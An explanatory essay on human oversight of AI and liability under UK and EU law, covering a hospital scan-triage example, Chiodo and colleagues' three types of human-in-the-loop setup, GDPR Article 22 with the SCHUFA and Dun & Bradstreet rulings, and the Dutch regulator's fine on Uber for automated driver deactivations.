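# Human oversight of AI in UK and EU law: gaps in the rules and ways to assign liability

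## Human oversight and liability: the basic concepts

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks, approves or can stop what an AI system does. Liability is the legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom require human oversight for some AI systems, and they apply lighter rules to a decision about someone when a human has taken a real part in it. Systems with a human overseer still cause harm, and a court may then have to decide how much of that harm the overseer caused.

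Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that scores lung scans for signs of cancer and moves those above a threshold to the front of the queue. A clinician then looks at every scan, with the score on the screen, and signs the result. One patient's scan scores low, and the clinician, working through a long list, signs it as clear. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan and is now much harder to treat.

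The clinician, the software company and the hospital each had some control over the outcome, which leaves open who should pay for the missed tumour. One reason to hold the clinician liable is that the clinician signed the scan and could have caught the tumour. The software company chose the threshold. The hospital chose the software, decided how many scans one clinician should sign in a day, and put the score where the clinician would see it before forming a view. The company and the hospital had therefore settled much of what made a miss likely before the clinician saw the scan.

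### The parties

The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, classifies organisations by what they do with a system. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. So the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital's own data team had built the tool and put it into service under the hospital's name, the hospital would be both.

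The clinician is the overseer, the person whom the hospital assigns to monitor, review, override or stop the system in use. The Act's original Article 3 contains 68 numbered definitions, but none for this person. It defines "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, importer, distributor or authorised representative, rather than in the ordinary sense of the person at the controls. An employed clinician is none of these, but a radiologist in solo practice who buys the same software is both a deployer and an overseer.

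The patient is the affected person. The Act applies to affected persons located in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But Article 3 does not define them either, and the Austrian regulator RTR does not include them in its list of the Act's "actors".

Other laws use different names for the same people. Product liability law refers to the "manufacturer", and data protection law to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The hospital in the example is a deployer and a controller, and probably the clinician's employer too. That last role may matter most to the patient, since an employer can be liable for wrongs its employees commit at work.

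### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and policymakers usually describe the human's position with standard labels. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) give the common meanings in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A human in the loop takes an active part while the system is in use. A human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. When the human is out of the loop, the system works without direct human intervention. Some writers add a human in command, who determines how the system works at a high level.

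The clinician who signs every scan is in the loop. If the software issued the results itself and the clinician watched a dashboard for anything odd, the clinician would be on the loop. If the software cleared low-scoring scans and nobody looked at them, the human would be out of the loop.

These labels are useful, but a single system can fit more than one of them. Even in the simple version of the example, the clinician is in the loop for the diagnosis but out of it for the queue, because the software orders the scans on its own. If the patient were harmed because the scan sat at the back of the queue for six weeks, the clinician's signature at the end would be irrelevant. The phrase "in the loop" also doesn't show how much a person can change. It covers both a clinician who studies each scan before seeing the score and one who clicks "confirm" several hundred times a day. A human-in-the-loop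 (HITL) setup determines when a human enters the process and what that human can change. Chiodo and colleagues therefore sort these setups into three formal types according to how the human's answer can affect the output.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

If a clinician signs off a scan and a diagnosis is missed, "the clinician was responsible" could mean that their signature helped cause the error, that checking scans was their job, that they deserve blame, or that they must pay compensation. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, using a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. An AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but nobody can sue it because it is not a legal person. Porter and colleagues also take the standard view in the literature that it cannot bear moral responsibility.

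Causal responsibility is the easiest sense to satisfy. Porter and colleagues use what lawyers call the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. In the scan case, one such set might contain the threshold that gave this scan a low score, a working day that left little time for low-scoring scans, and the clinician's signature. Together they are enough for the tumour to go unnoticed. If removing any one would leave the others insufficient, each is a cause, and so the company, the hospital and the clinician all have causal responsibility. The test does not rank them or single out whoever acted last.

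Having a role in the process is a separate matter, and it brings tasks and sometimes moral or legal duties. Porter and colleagues argue that it is unfair to impose a role unless it is clearly defined, suited to the context, feasible and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unfeasible role is having to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds. A hospital could create such a conflict by telling a clinician to study every scan closely and also to finish the list by six o'clock. They also object to a UNESCO recommendation that liability for AI-based decisions should "always ultimately be attributable" to people according to their role. On their account, a person must hold a role to be liable, but a system can behave unexpectedly without anyone in a role having done wrong.

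Moral responsibility requires more, namely that the person helped cause the outcome, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have failed in a duty. The clinician may not meet the foresight condition if the software tends to miss one kind of tumour and only the company knew. Someone who is blamed anyway is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone.

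The conditions of control and foresight also bear on a common argument for having a human in the loop. According to this argument, an autonomous system cannot be to blame for harm, and the people around it may have had too little control or knowledge to be to blame either, so a human is needed in the loop to ensure that someone is answerable. Porter and colleagues reply that this can be plainly unfair, because adding a person to the process does not give that person control over it. Other scholars doubt that this gap in responsibility exists in most cases, because the managers or commanders who chose to deploy the system controlled that choice and knew it carried risk. If these scholars are right, the argument for adding a human just to have someone to hold responsible is much weaker, though the human may still be worth having for safety.

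Legal responsibility depends on the rule a claimant relies on. For negligence, the main route to compensation in common law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused the harm by doing so. A careless defendant who owed no duty or caused no harm is therefore not liable in negligence. Strict liability does not require proof of fault, so a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product without having been careless. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault.

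Porter and colleagues worry most about the overseer becoming a "liability sink", who bears alone a burden that several parties should in fairness share, often because the overseer is the easiest to sue. They cite a 2018 case in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been negligent and was sentenced for endangerment. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues write that the driver "alone carried liability". That seems a little strong, since companies usually pay to settle such claims, but because of the settlement no civil court examined the company's conduct.

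### Duties before harm and compensation after it

Some legal duties apply before anything has gone wrong. They cover how providers design a system, whom deployers assign to oversee it, and what information that person gets. Regulators can enforce these duties without waiting for an injury. If a rule requires overseers to be trained, a hospital that assigns an untrained clinician to oversee the software breaches it immediately, even if that clinician reads every scan correctly.

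To get compensation, the patient has to bring a claim. Either a court decides whether anyone must pay and how much, or the parties settle based on what they expect a court to decide. A regulator's fine goes to the state, so it doesn't cover the patient's lost income or extra treatment. The two systems can also reach different results on the same facts. A hospital may satisfy every regulator and still lose a negligence case over one careless reading. A provider may also neglect a design duty for years without causing a loss that anyone could claim for.

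The AI Act deals almost entirely with duties that apply before harm occurs. The European Commission proposed a companion law on compensation, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found problems with both preventive duties and liability. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. It also objects that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot risks or prevent harm. In the scan case, that would mean a contract that makes the hospital pay for harm caused by the company's threshold.

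### The laws in play

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | What it governs | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), 2016 | Use of personal data, including solely automated decisions about people | Yes, since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties of providers, deployers and others in the AI supply chain | In part; the duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet |
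| Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 | Amends the AI Act and postpones the high-risk duties | Yes, in force since 27 July 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | Strict liability for defective products, including software | Not yet; it covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The UK's version of the GDPR | Yes; most of the changes since 5 February 2026 |
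| Consumer Protection Act 1987 (UK) | Strict liability for defective products | Yes |
| Common law of negligence (UK) | Compensation for harm from a breach of a duty of care | Yes; judges developed it, so it has no start date |

UK and EU law differ because the UK left the EU but kept its own versions of rules it already had, including the GDPR and the Consumer Protection Act. That Act had implemented the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, as Amos-Stone explains in *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* (2026). The EU has since passed the AI Act and replaced the 1985 directive with one that has "no direct bearing on English law" (Sheridan, *Tightening the Net*, 2026). The UK has loosened its own limits on automated decisions, but Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) says this does not apply to decisions involving special category data, such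 as health records.

More change may come in the UK. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, published its *Product liability* consultation paper on 8 October 2026 and is taking responses until 14 January 2027. When the review began, EM Law (2025) noted that it would consider, among other things, whether the 1987 Act deals adequately with software.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected. In the corrected text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the 1985 directive still governs products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. Claims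 over older products will continue under the 1985 rules for years.

The AI Act has a much longer gap between entering into force and applying. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that software counts as high-risk if it is itself a medical device and needs a third-party safety assessment, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms the 2028 date for such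 systems. If the scan software is such a device and the hospital is in the EU, the Act's high-risk duties will not bind the company or the hospital for another twenty months, and a patient whose tumour they miss in the meantime will have to rely on other law.

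## Three ways to place a human in an AI decision process

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chiodo and colleagues base their three types of human-in-the-loop setup on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Their basic test is whether the human's answer can make some results possible or rule them out.

### The machine and the person it consults

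An oracle machine is an idealised computer that follows a fixed program but can send questions to an outside source, called the oracle. The machine writes a question on a special tape, the oracle instantly replaces it with an answer, and the program continues. When the program halts, the contents of that tape are the output. The program has no access to how the oracle reaches its answers.

Chiodo and colleagues treat the software and the workflow around it as the machine, and the human as the oracle, a function f that turns a question w into an answer f(w). The developer has to build the machine without knowing f. If developers could predict every answer a clinician would give, they could program those answers in and do without the clinician.

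Since the human's answers are open, the machine on its own defines a tree of possible runs, which may fork wherever the human answers a question. A question is a real query if at least two of its branches have different sets of possible outputs. Asking the clinician to choose a light or dark screen background is not a real query, because both branches have the same set of possible diagnoses. An interruption that the machine did not invite also counts as a query.

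The human can also answer any query with a stop symbol, written "!", which makes the machine halt immediately with no output. Chiodo and colleagues ignore this option when deciding whether a query is real, so a button that can only stop the process does not count as a real query, however important it may be for safety.

### Trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction

In trivial monitoring, the process contains no real query to the human, who can let it run or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, a rule that gives an output for every input, without help from the oracle. If x is the scan and h is the software's calculation, the result is h(x) regardless of who is monitoring.

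Endpoint action has exactly one real query. It comes at the end, and the human's answer is the output, so the result is f(h(x)). This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and takes the answer as it stands. (The name reflects the fact that many different inputs can lead to the same question.)

Involved interaction has more than one real query, and the number need not be limited in advance. It corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer to choose the next question. The clinician's first answer might be a = f(h₁(x)), and the next question, h₂(x, a), depends on both the scan and that answer. Chiodo and colleagues compare the process to ping-pong.

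The hospital could use its scan software in any of these ways. Under trivial monitoring, the software would label each scan "clear" or "recall" and send the label to the patient's record. The clinician could block a label but not replace it. For the patient whose tumour the software missed, blocking the "clear" label would help only if the hospital had another procedure for reading the scan.

The original example is an endpoint action because the result is whichever decision the clinician signs, "clear" or "recall". A clinician who saw the tumour could recall the patient even if the software scored the scan 5 out of 100.

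In involved interaction, the clinician might begin by marking anything that looks abnormal, before seeing any score. The software would analyse those areas, look for similar ones elsewhere, and ask the clinician for facts about each, such as whether a spot was already there on last year's scan. If the spot is new, the software removes "clear" from the available results and may show further areas for comparison. The number of rounds depends on what they find. This gives them several chances to find the tumour, but each scan takes longer. If the hospital still expects the same number of scans each day, the clinician has more to do in the same time.

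### When the clinician follows a cut-off

Suppose the clinician in the endpoint action is pressed for time and starts signing "clear" whenever the score is under 50. The human function f is now a comparison with 50, which the software could do itself, so the result depends on the scan alone. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as slipping back into trivial monitoring, and they read the EU court's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores the same way.

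This stretches their definition a little. Whether a query is real depends on what an answer could change, and a clinician who has followed the cut-off all week could still decide differently tomorrow. The tree of possible runs hasn't changed, only the clinician's habit. So the scheme contains two tests, one for the power the design gives the human and one for how the human uses it. The company and the hospital control the design, while the habit may be the clinician's own fault or the result of a workload that leaves time for nothing else. An inspector who read only the software's documentation would class the setup as an endpoint action and not learn about the cut-off.

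### The case for involved interaction

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly for a mathematical reason. Computability theorists usually start with a problem and ask which oracles would solve it, but a hospital starts with the clinicians it has and needs to know which problems it can solve with them. A machine that can question a human repeatedly can solve every problem it could solve with one final question, and some that it could not. Repeated consultation therefore lets the hospital solve more problems with the same clinicians.

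The practical argument is that more queries give the clinician more chances to use judgement and catch a mistake before the result is final. Each query must also be understandable to a human, so the queries reveal something about what the software is doing and divide one large black box into several smaller ones. The workload can be more manageable too. In their example of a route planner, a driver could answer 20 yes-or-no questions instead of choosing from a single menu of every combination of answers, which would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries.

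The route planner example also shows a weakness in the mathematical argument. Because the 20 questions form a fixed list, a machine could combine them into one very large question at the end. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge this and place such a list only slightly above endpoint action. A Turing reduction shows its full power when the questions depend on earlier answers and their number has no preset limit. Yet most drivers would find the list of 20 far easier than the menu of a million, because its format suits human attention, which has little to do with computability theory.

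Chiodo and colleagues did not run an experiment to see whether people in involved interactions make safer decisions. They accept that long exchanges can tire people, let biases build up and make it harder to trace an error to one party. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which covers AI agents, suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies, rather than at every routine step. Someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in a detail that the plan leaves out. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person is only notified and has no control over that action. On this view, a hospital might do better to ask one well-timed question about the unusual scans than ten about every scan.

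### Checking which setup a company has built

An inspector can easily show that a process includes a human, but showing that it needs one is much harder. The inspector has to rule out every simpler process that would give the same results, and no single example can do that. Chiodo and colleagues call this the technical difficulty.

An inspector with access to the software could still learn a lot by rerunning old cases with only the clinician's answers changed. If the results never changed, the answers would probably have no effect. Reruns would not expose a clinician who follows a cut-off, since the software would respond to a different answer if it received one. To detect this, the inspector would have to compare the clinician's decisions with the scores. Even a perfect match would not prove that the clinician had followed the cut-off, because the clinician might have studied every scan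 and agreed with the software.

A question put to a human can pass the formal test and still be pointless. Chiodo and colleagues imagine software that asks a human for the sum of 1 and 1. The answer might steer the process, but the software could have worked it out itself, so a court may not regard the human's part as "meaningful".

They also raise the moral difficulty that the exchange could be a facade. A company might collect the clinician's honest judgement and then have the software ignore it or act against it. The formal test excludes software that ignores the judgement, since a question whose answer changes nothing is not a real query, but it doesn't exclude software that acts against it. If the software recalls every patient the clinician clears and clears every patient the clinician recalls, the clinician has a great deal of influence over the result, but the effect is the opposite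 of what the clinician intended.

### Problems with counting queries

Chiodo and colleagues write the human as f, but they don't assume that the human always gives the same answer to the same question. The time of day can be part of the question, and they cite a study of about 35,000 prostate MRI readings in which radiologists became more pessimistic later in the day. The symbol f can also stand for several people, or for one person who flips a coin every morning. By "fixed" they mean that the developer has at best a very weak influence on the answers.

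That assumption is doubtful, because a developer who displays the score before the clinician has looked at the scan may well influence the answer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, write that the word "loop" obscures, among other things, the order in which human and machine contribute, what each can see and who acts by default. The formal scheme can include the score in the question, but it still applies the label "endpoint action" whether the clinician sees the score before or after looking at the scan.

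A person can also answer many real queries and have very little power over the result. For example, software might ask a clinician 12 questions about a scan, each of which can add at most one point to the score, and then print a report with the score and a result. If the threshold for recall is 50, a scan that starts at 20 can reach at most 32, so the patient is not recalled whatever the clinician says. Each question is still a real query because it changes which scores could appear in the report, and the process is formally an involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues warn that many small exchanges may not change the output enough, but their definition doesn't specify how much is enough.

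The opposite problem arises when the clinician makes the final decision. Suppose the clinician and the software go back and forth for ten minutes, and the clinician is then free to sign either "clear" or "recall". Both results remained possible whatever the clinician answered earlier, so none of the questions was a real query, and the setup is an endpoint action. In the involved version of the scan example, the early answers count only because some of them rule out "clear". Read strictly, the scheme gives its highest grade to a process that restricts the clinician's final decision, which is surely not the intention.

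Chiodo and colleagues give a related example in which a machine is trying to guess an integer n and knows only that n = m + k. Learning whether m is even leaves every integer possible, so that question is not a real query. Then learning whether k is even settles whether n is odd or even, so that question is real, but only because the machine already has the answer about m. They conclude that one has to look at the whole computation. A better measure might be how far each answer shifts the likely result, though this would require data on how clinicians respond.

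Some ordinary systems fall outside all three types. If a clinician enters a finding and the software converts it into a follow-up date, the software makes one real query to the clinician, but the clinician's answer is not the output. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out such intermediate types to study the simplest and the most complicated cases. But what happens after the human's answer can matter a lot, even in pure mathematics. A machine can use an oracle for which programs run forever to determine which ones stop if it may reverse the oracle's answer, but a many-one reduction doesn't allow that reversal.

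The scheme's treatment of stopping is harder to apply in law. Suppose a bank's software drafts a loan offer, and an employee can let it go out or stop it. The only formal output is the offer, so this is trivial monitoring. But an applicant whose offer is stopped has been refused a loan, and a refusal can have legal effects. If "no loan" counts as an output, the same choice becomes a real query and the employee performs an endpoint action. The scheme works better for machines that can safely do nothing than for decisions that someone is waiting for.

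*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) avoids this difficulty by asking what happens if the human does nothing. If no result can go out until the human acts, the human is a "gate" and is in the loop. If results go out by default and the human can intervene, the human is a "switch" and is on the loop. The two schemes can classify the same person in opposite ways. A clinician who must confirm each label, and can otherwise only stop the process, is a gate for Baum and Laux, even if the click is routine. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring and place it on the loop. A clinician who watches a dashboard and can rewrite any result before its release is a switch for Baum and Laux, but has a real query in Chiodo and colleagues' scheme.

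When the clinician is off sick, unread scans pile up behind a gate, whereas a switch lets results go out to patients without anyone having looked at them. A patient would want to know which of these is in place, as well as how much the clinician could have changed. But a gate guarantees only that someone clicked, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from this taxonomy that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

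Baum and Laux also include people who review a system periodically and correct its future behaviour. A clinician might notice over several months that the software misses one kind of tumour and persuade the hospital to lower the threshold. Counting queries within a single scan would leave out this contribution, even though it could help more patients than signing off any one scan.

### What the human is there to do

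Ranking setups by how much the human can change makes sense if the human is there to change things. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) starts from the human's purpose instead. The three American law professors complain that policymakers often add a human to a process without saying what the person is supposed to do. They identify nine possible roles, which can overlap.

| Role | Purpose | How it might look in the hospital |
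|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | The clinician recalls a patient whose tumour the software scored low |
| Resilience | Act as a backstop or stop the system when it fails | The clinician reads scans unaided during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | The clinician explains why the patient needs no further tests |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as more than data | A doctor considers the patient's own case |
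| Accountability | Make someone answerable | The clinician's name is on the result |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | The hospital advertises that a doctor reviews every scan |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Results go out no faster than a person can read scans |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | The hospital keeps its radiologists |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A nurse turns a patient's description into medical terms for the software |

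The most familiar reason to involve a human is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It could accuse people and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The reviewers may have seen a different mix of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, and 44% is still a very high error rate. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

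The role determines how much power the human needs. As Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify the result needs insight into how the machine reached it, but need not be able to change it. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb blame, may need no power at all. A setup with no real queries could therefore suit a doctor whose job is to explain results, but it would be useless for correcting a wrong label. Trivial monitoring can also be enough for an emergency stop.

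A list of purposes can't replace the formal scheme, because it doesn't show whether a person has the power the role requires. Crootof and colleagues count people who merely rubber-stamp decisions as humans in the loop, since they want to study laws that put people in that position. They also show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how one describes the task. If a lift's task is to move between floors, it has had no human in the loop since the operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger makes most of the decisions. The formal types also depend on how one describes the task, so the clinician's endpoint action on the diagnosis doesn't extend to the queue.

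The stated purpose of a human's role can also be misleading. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have good reason to say they are needed to catch errors, though sometimes they are needed. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role, or at least to make the companies that design and use these systems specify it. They expect designers to be reluctant to admit that someone is there as a liability sponge, so they suggest lighter regulatory scrutiny for companies that can defend their description of the role, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse to give one.

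## EU data protection law: when a human reviewer makes a decision no longer automated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the decisions that software may make about people on its own, whether or not the software counts as AI. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person has rights they would not have if an employee had refused it. Those rights therefore depend on how much an employee must do before the decision stops being "solely automated".

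### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals, which explain the GDPR's purpose, give the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, finances or performance at work.

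The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody invokes it (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, sounds as if people have to object first, but the court rejected that reading.

There are three exceptions. A company may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as health records. If the hospital's software cleared low-scoring scans by itself, and this significantly affected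 patients, the hospital would need their explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and a contract with them would not be enough.

A human can be involved before or after the decision. If someone takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply, and the company does not have to provide a human afterwards. If nobody does, the person affected can ask for a human after the decision.

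### The regulators' test for a meaningful review

The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of national regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), interpreted it in guidelines revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, but not if the software makes a recommendation and a person weighs other factors before deciding.

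A review can fail this test in several ways. A reviewer lacks authority if they need a manager's permission to depart from the score, and lacks competence if they do not know what it measures. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot consider the relevant data. The clinician who signs "clear" whenever the score is under 50 has both authority and competence, but ignores the scan. The test therefore covers what reviewers do as well as what the design allows them to do.

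Chiodo and colleagues say regulators currently understand meaningful oversight as an endpoint action, in which the human's answer to one final question is the output. This is roughly the minimum under the guidelines, which do not require human input at an earlier stage or require the software to show how it reached its recommendation. The guidelines also date from before software routinely wrote the case summaries that reviewers read. A reviewer who relies on such a summary may honestly believe they have considered all the relevant data, even though the software selected what to include.

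The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), looked more closely at working conditions. In guidance it put out for consultation in March 2025, it warned that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the outcome of a review. Considering these conditions makes the test more realistic, since a hospital could give its clinicians full authority but only 20 seconds per scan. But regulators' guidance does not bind the courts, and neither document sets a minimum review time or a rate at which reviewers should disagree with the software.

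### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

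The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the processing counted as automated. The CJEU held that the score significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. It added that treating the score as only preparation for the lender's decision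 would risk letting companies get around Article 22. If a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, the agency that produces it must fit one of the article's exceptions.

Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case differently. They treat the bank as the human in what looked like an endpoint action. They argue that because the bank accepted applicants above a threshold and rejected those below it, its role was reduced to trivial monitoring, where the human can only let the process run or stop it. In their view, this made the decision solely automated, and SCHUFA violated Article 22.

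That goes further than the ruling. The CJEU treated the score itself as the automated decision, made before anyone at the bank had seen it. It did not examine what the bank's employees did, or rule that a decision remains solely automated when the human review is only token, although the regulators' guidelines do take that position. The bank's reliance on the score mattered only as evidence that the score had a significant effect. For that evidence, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

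The CJEU also did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. It left open whether German law authorised the scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that it did, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden to decide this point.

The two readings lead to different remedies. If the problem was that the bank was passive, closer review by its employees would solve it. Under the ruling, however, the score could still be SCHUFA's automated decision even if an employee read every file closely, as long as low scores almost always led to refusal. The duties would then fall on SCHUFA, which is sensible because SCHUFA knows how the score works.

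Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem with an involved interaction, in which the bank answers several questions during the calculation, such as whether the applicant's postcode is relevant or what to use in place of a missing credit history. If the answers reflected real judgement, the score might no longer be solely automated. But a bank with thousands of applicants would be tempted to reuse one set of standard answers. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a simple procedure might be able to answer all the questions, and rely on SCHUFA's incentive to prevent this.

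The judgment does not settle how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply. Refusing low-scoring applicants in "almost all cases" is enough, but the CJEU gave no figure, so a bank that refuses 70% of them cannot be sure whether it is covered. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same organisation calculates the score and makes the decision. Suppose a bank builds its own scoring model and its employees follow it 97% of the time. The bank can explain the score, which removes one of the CJEU's main concerns, and it could argue that only its employee's decision counts as the "decision". An applicant could reply that the CJEU's broad meaning of that word does not depend on who calculated the score. The hospital could face the same dispute over a low cancer score that nearly always leads to "clear".

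### What the company has to explain

A company that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA had offered OQ an outline and cited trade secrecy for the rest. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on how much a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's finances too weak.

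The CJEU held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company might instead show how different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that they scored 46, that the cut-off was 50, and that they would have scored 53 without one missed payment. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

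This right is useful but tied to Article 22. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, wording that leaves some room for a wider duty. Even so, a bank whose employee made the final decision can argue that it owes the applicant a copy of their personal data but not an explanation of how the software used it.

### Uber: no reviewer and a nominal reviewer

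In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took to the French regulator. The case then passed to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

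The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). It suspended a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or a low rating, and drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Drivers without an account could not earn through Uber, so the effect was clearly significant.

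The AP found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement and had not told drivers enough about them. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that computers must not be left to decide matters with serious consequences for people. This is slightly too broad as a summary of Article 22, whose exceptions allow some such decisions.

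The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Rijo calculates that the cap for Uber was about €1.78 billion, so the AP imposed a little under half the maximum. The published decision does not divide the fine between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers. The drivers would have to claim compensation separately.

Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Gore-Langton reports that, according to Uber, its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. The EDPB states that Uber has stopped the violations. But Uber's assurance about automated systems covers only permanent deactivation, and a driver whom the software suspends for two weeks still loses two weeks' income. How much human review protects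 that driver depends on whether it happens before or after the suspension.

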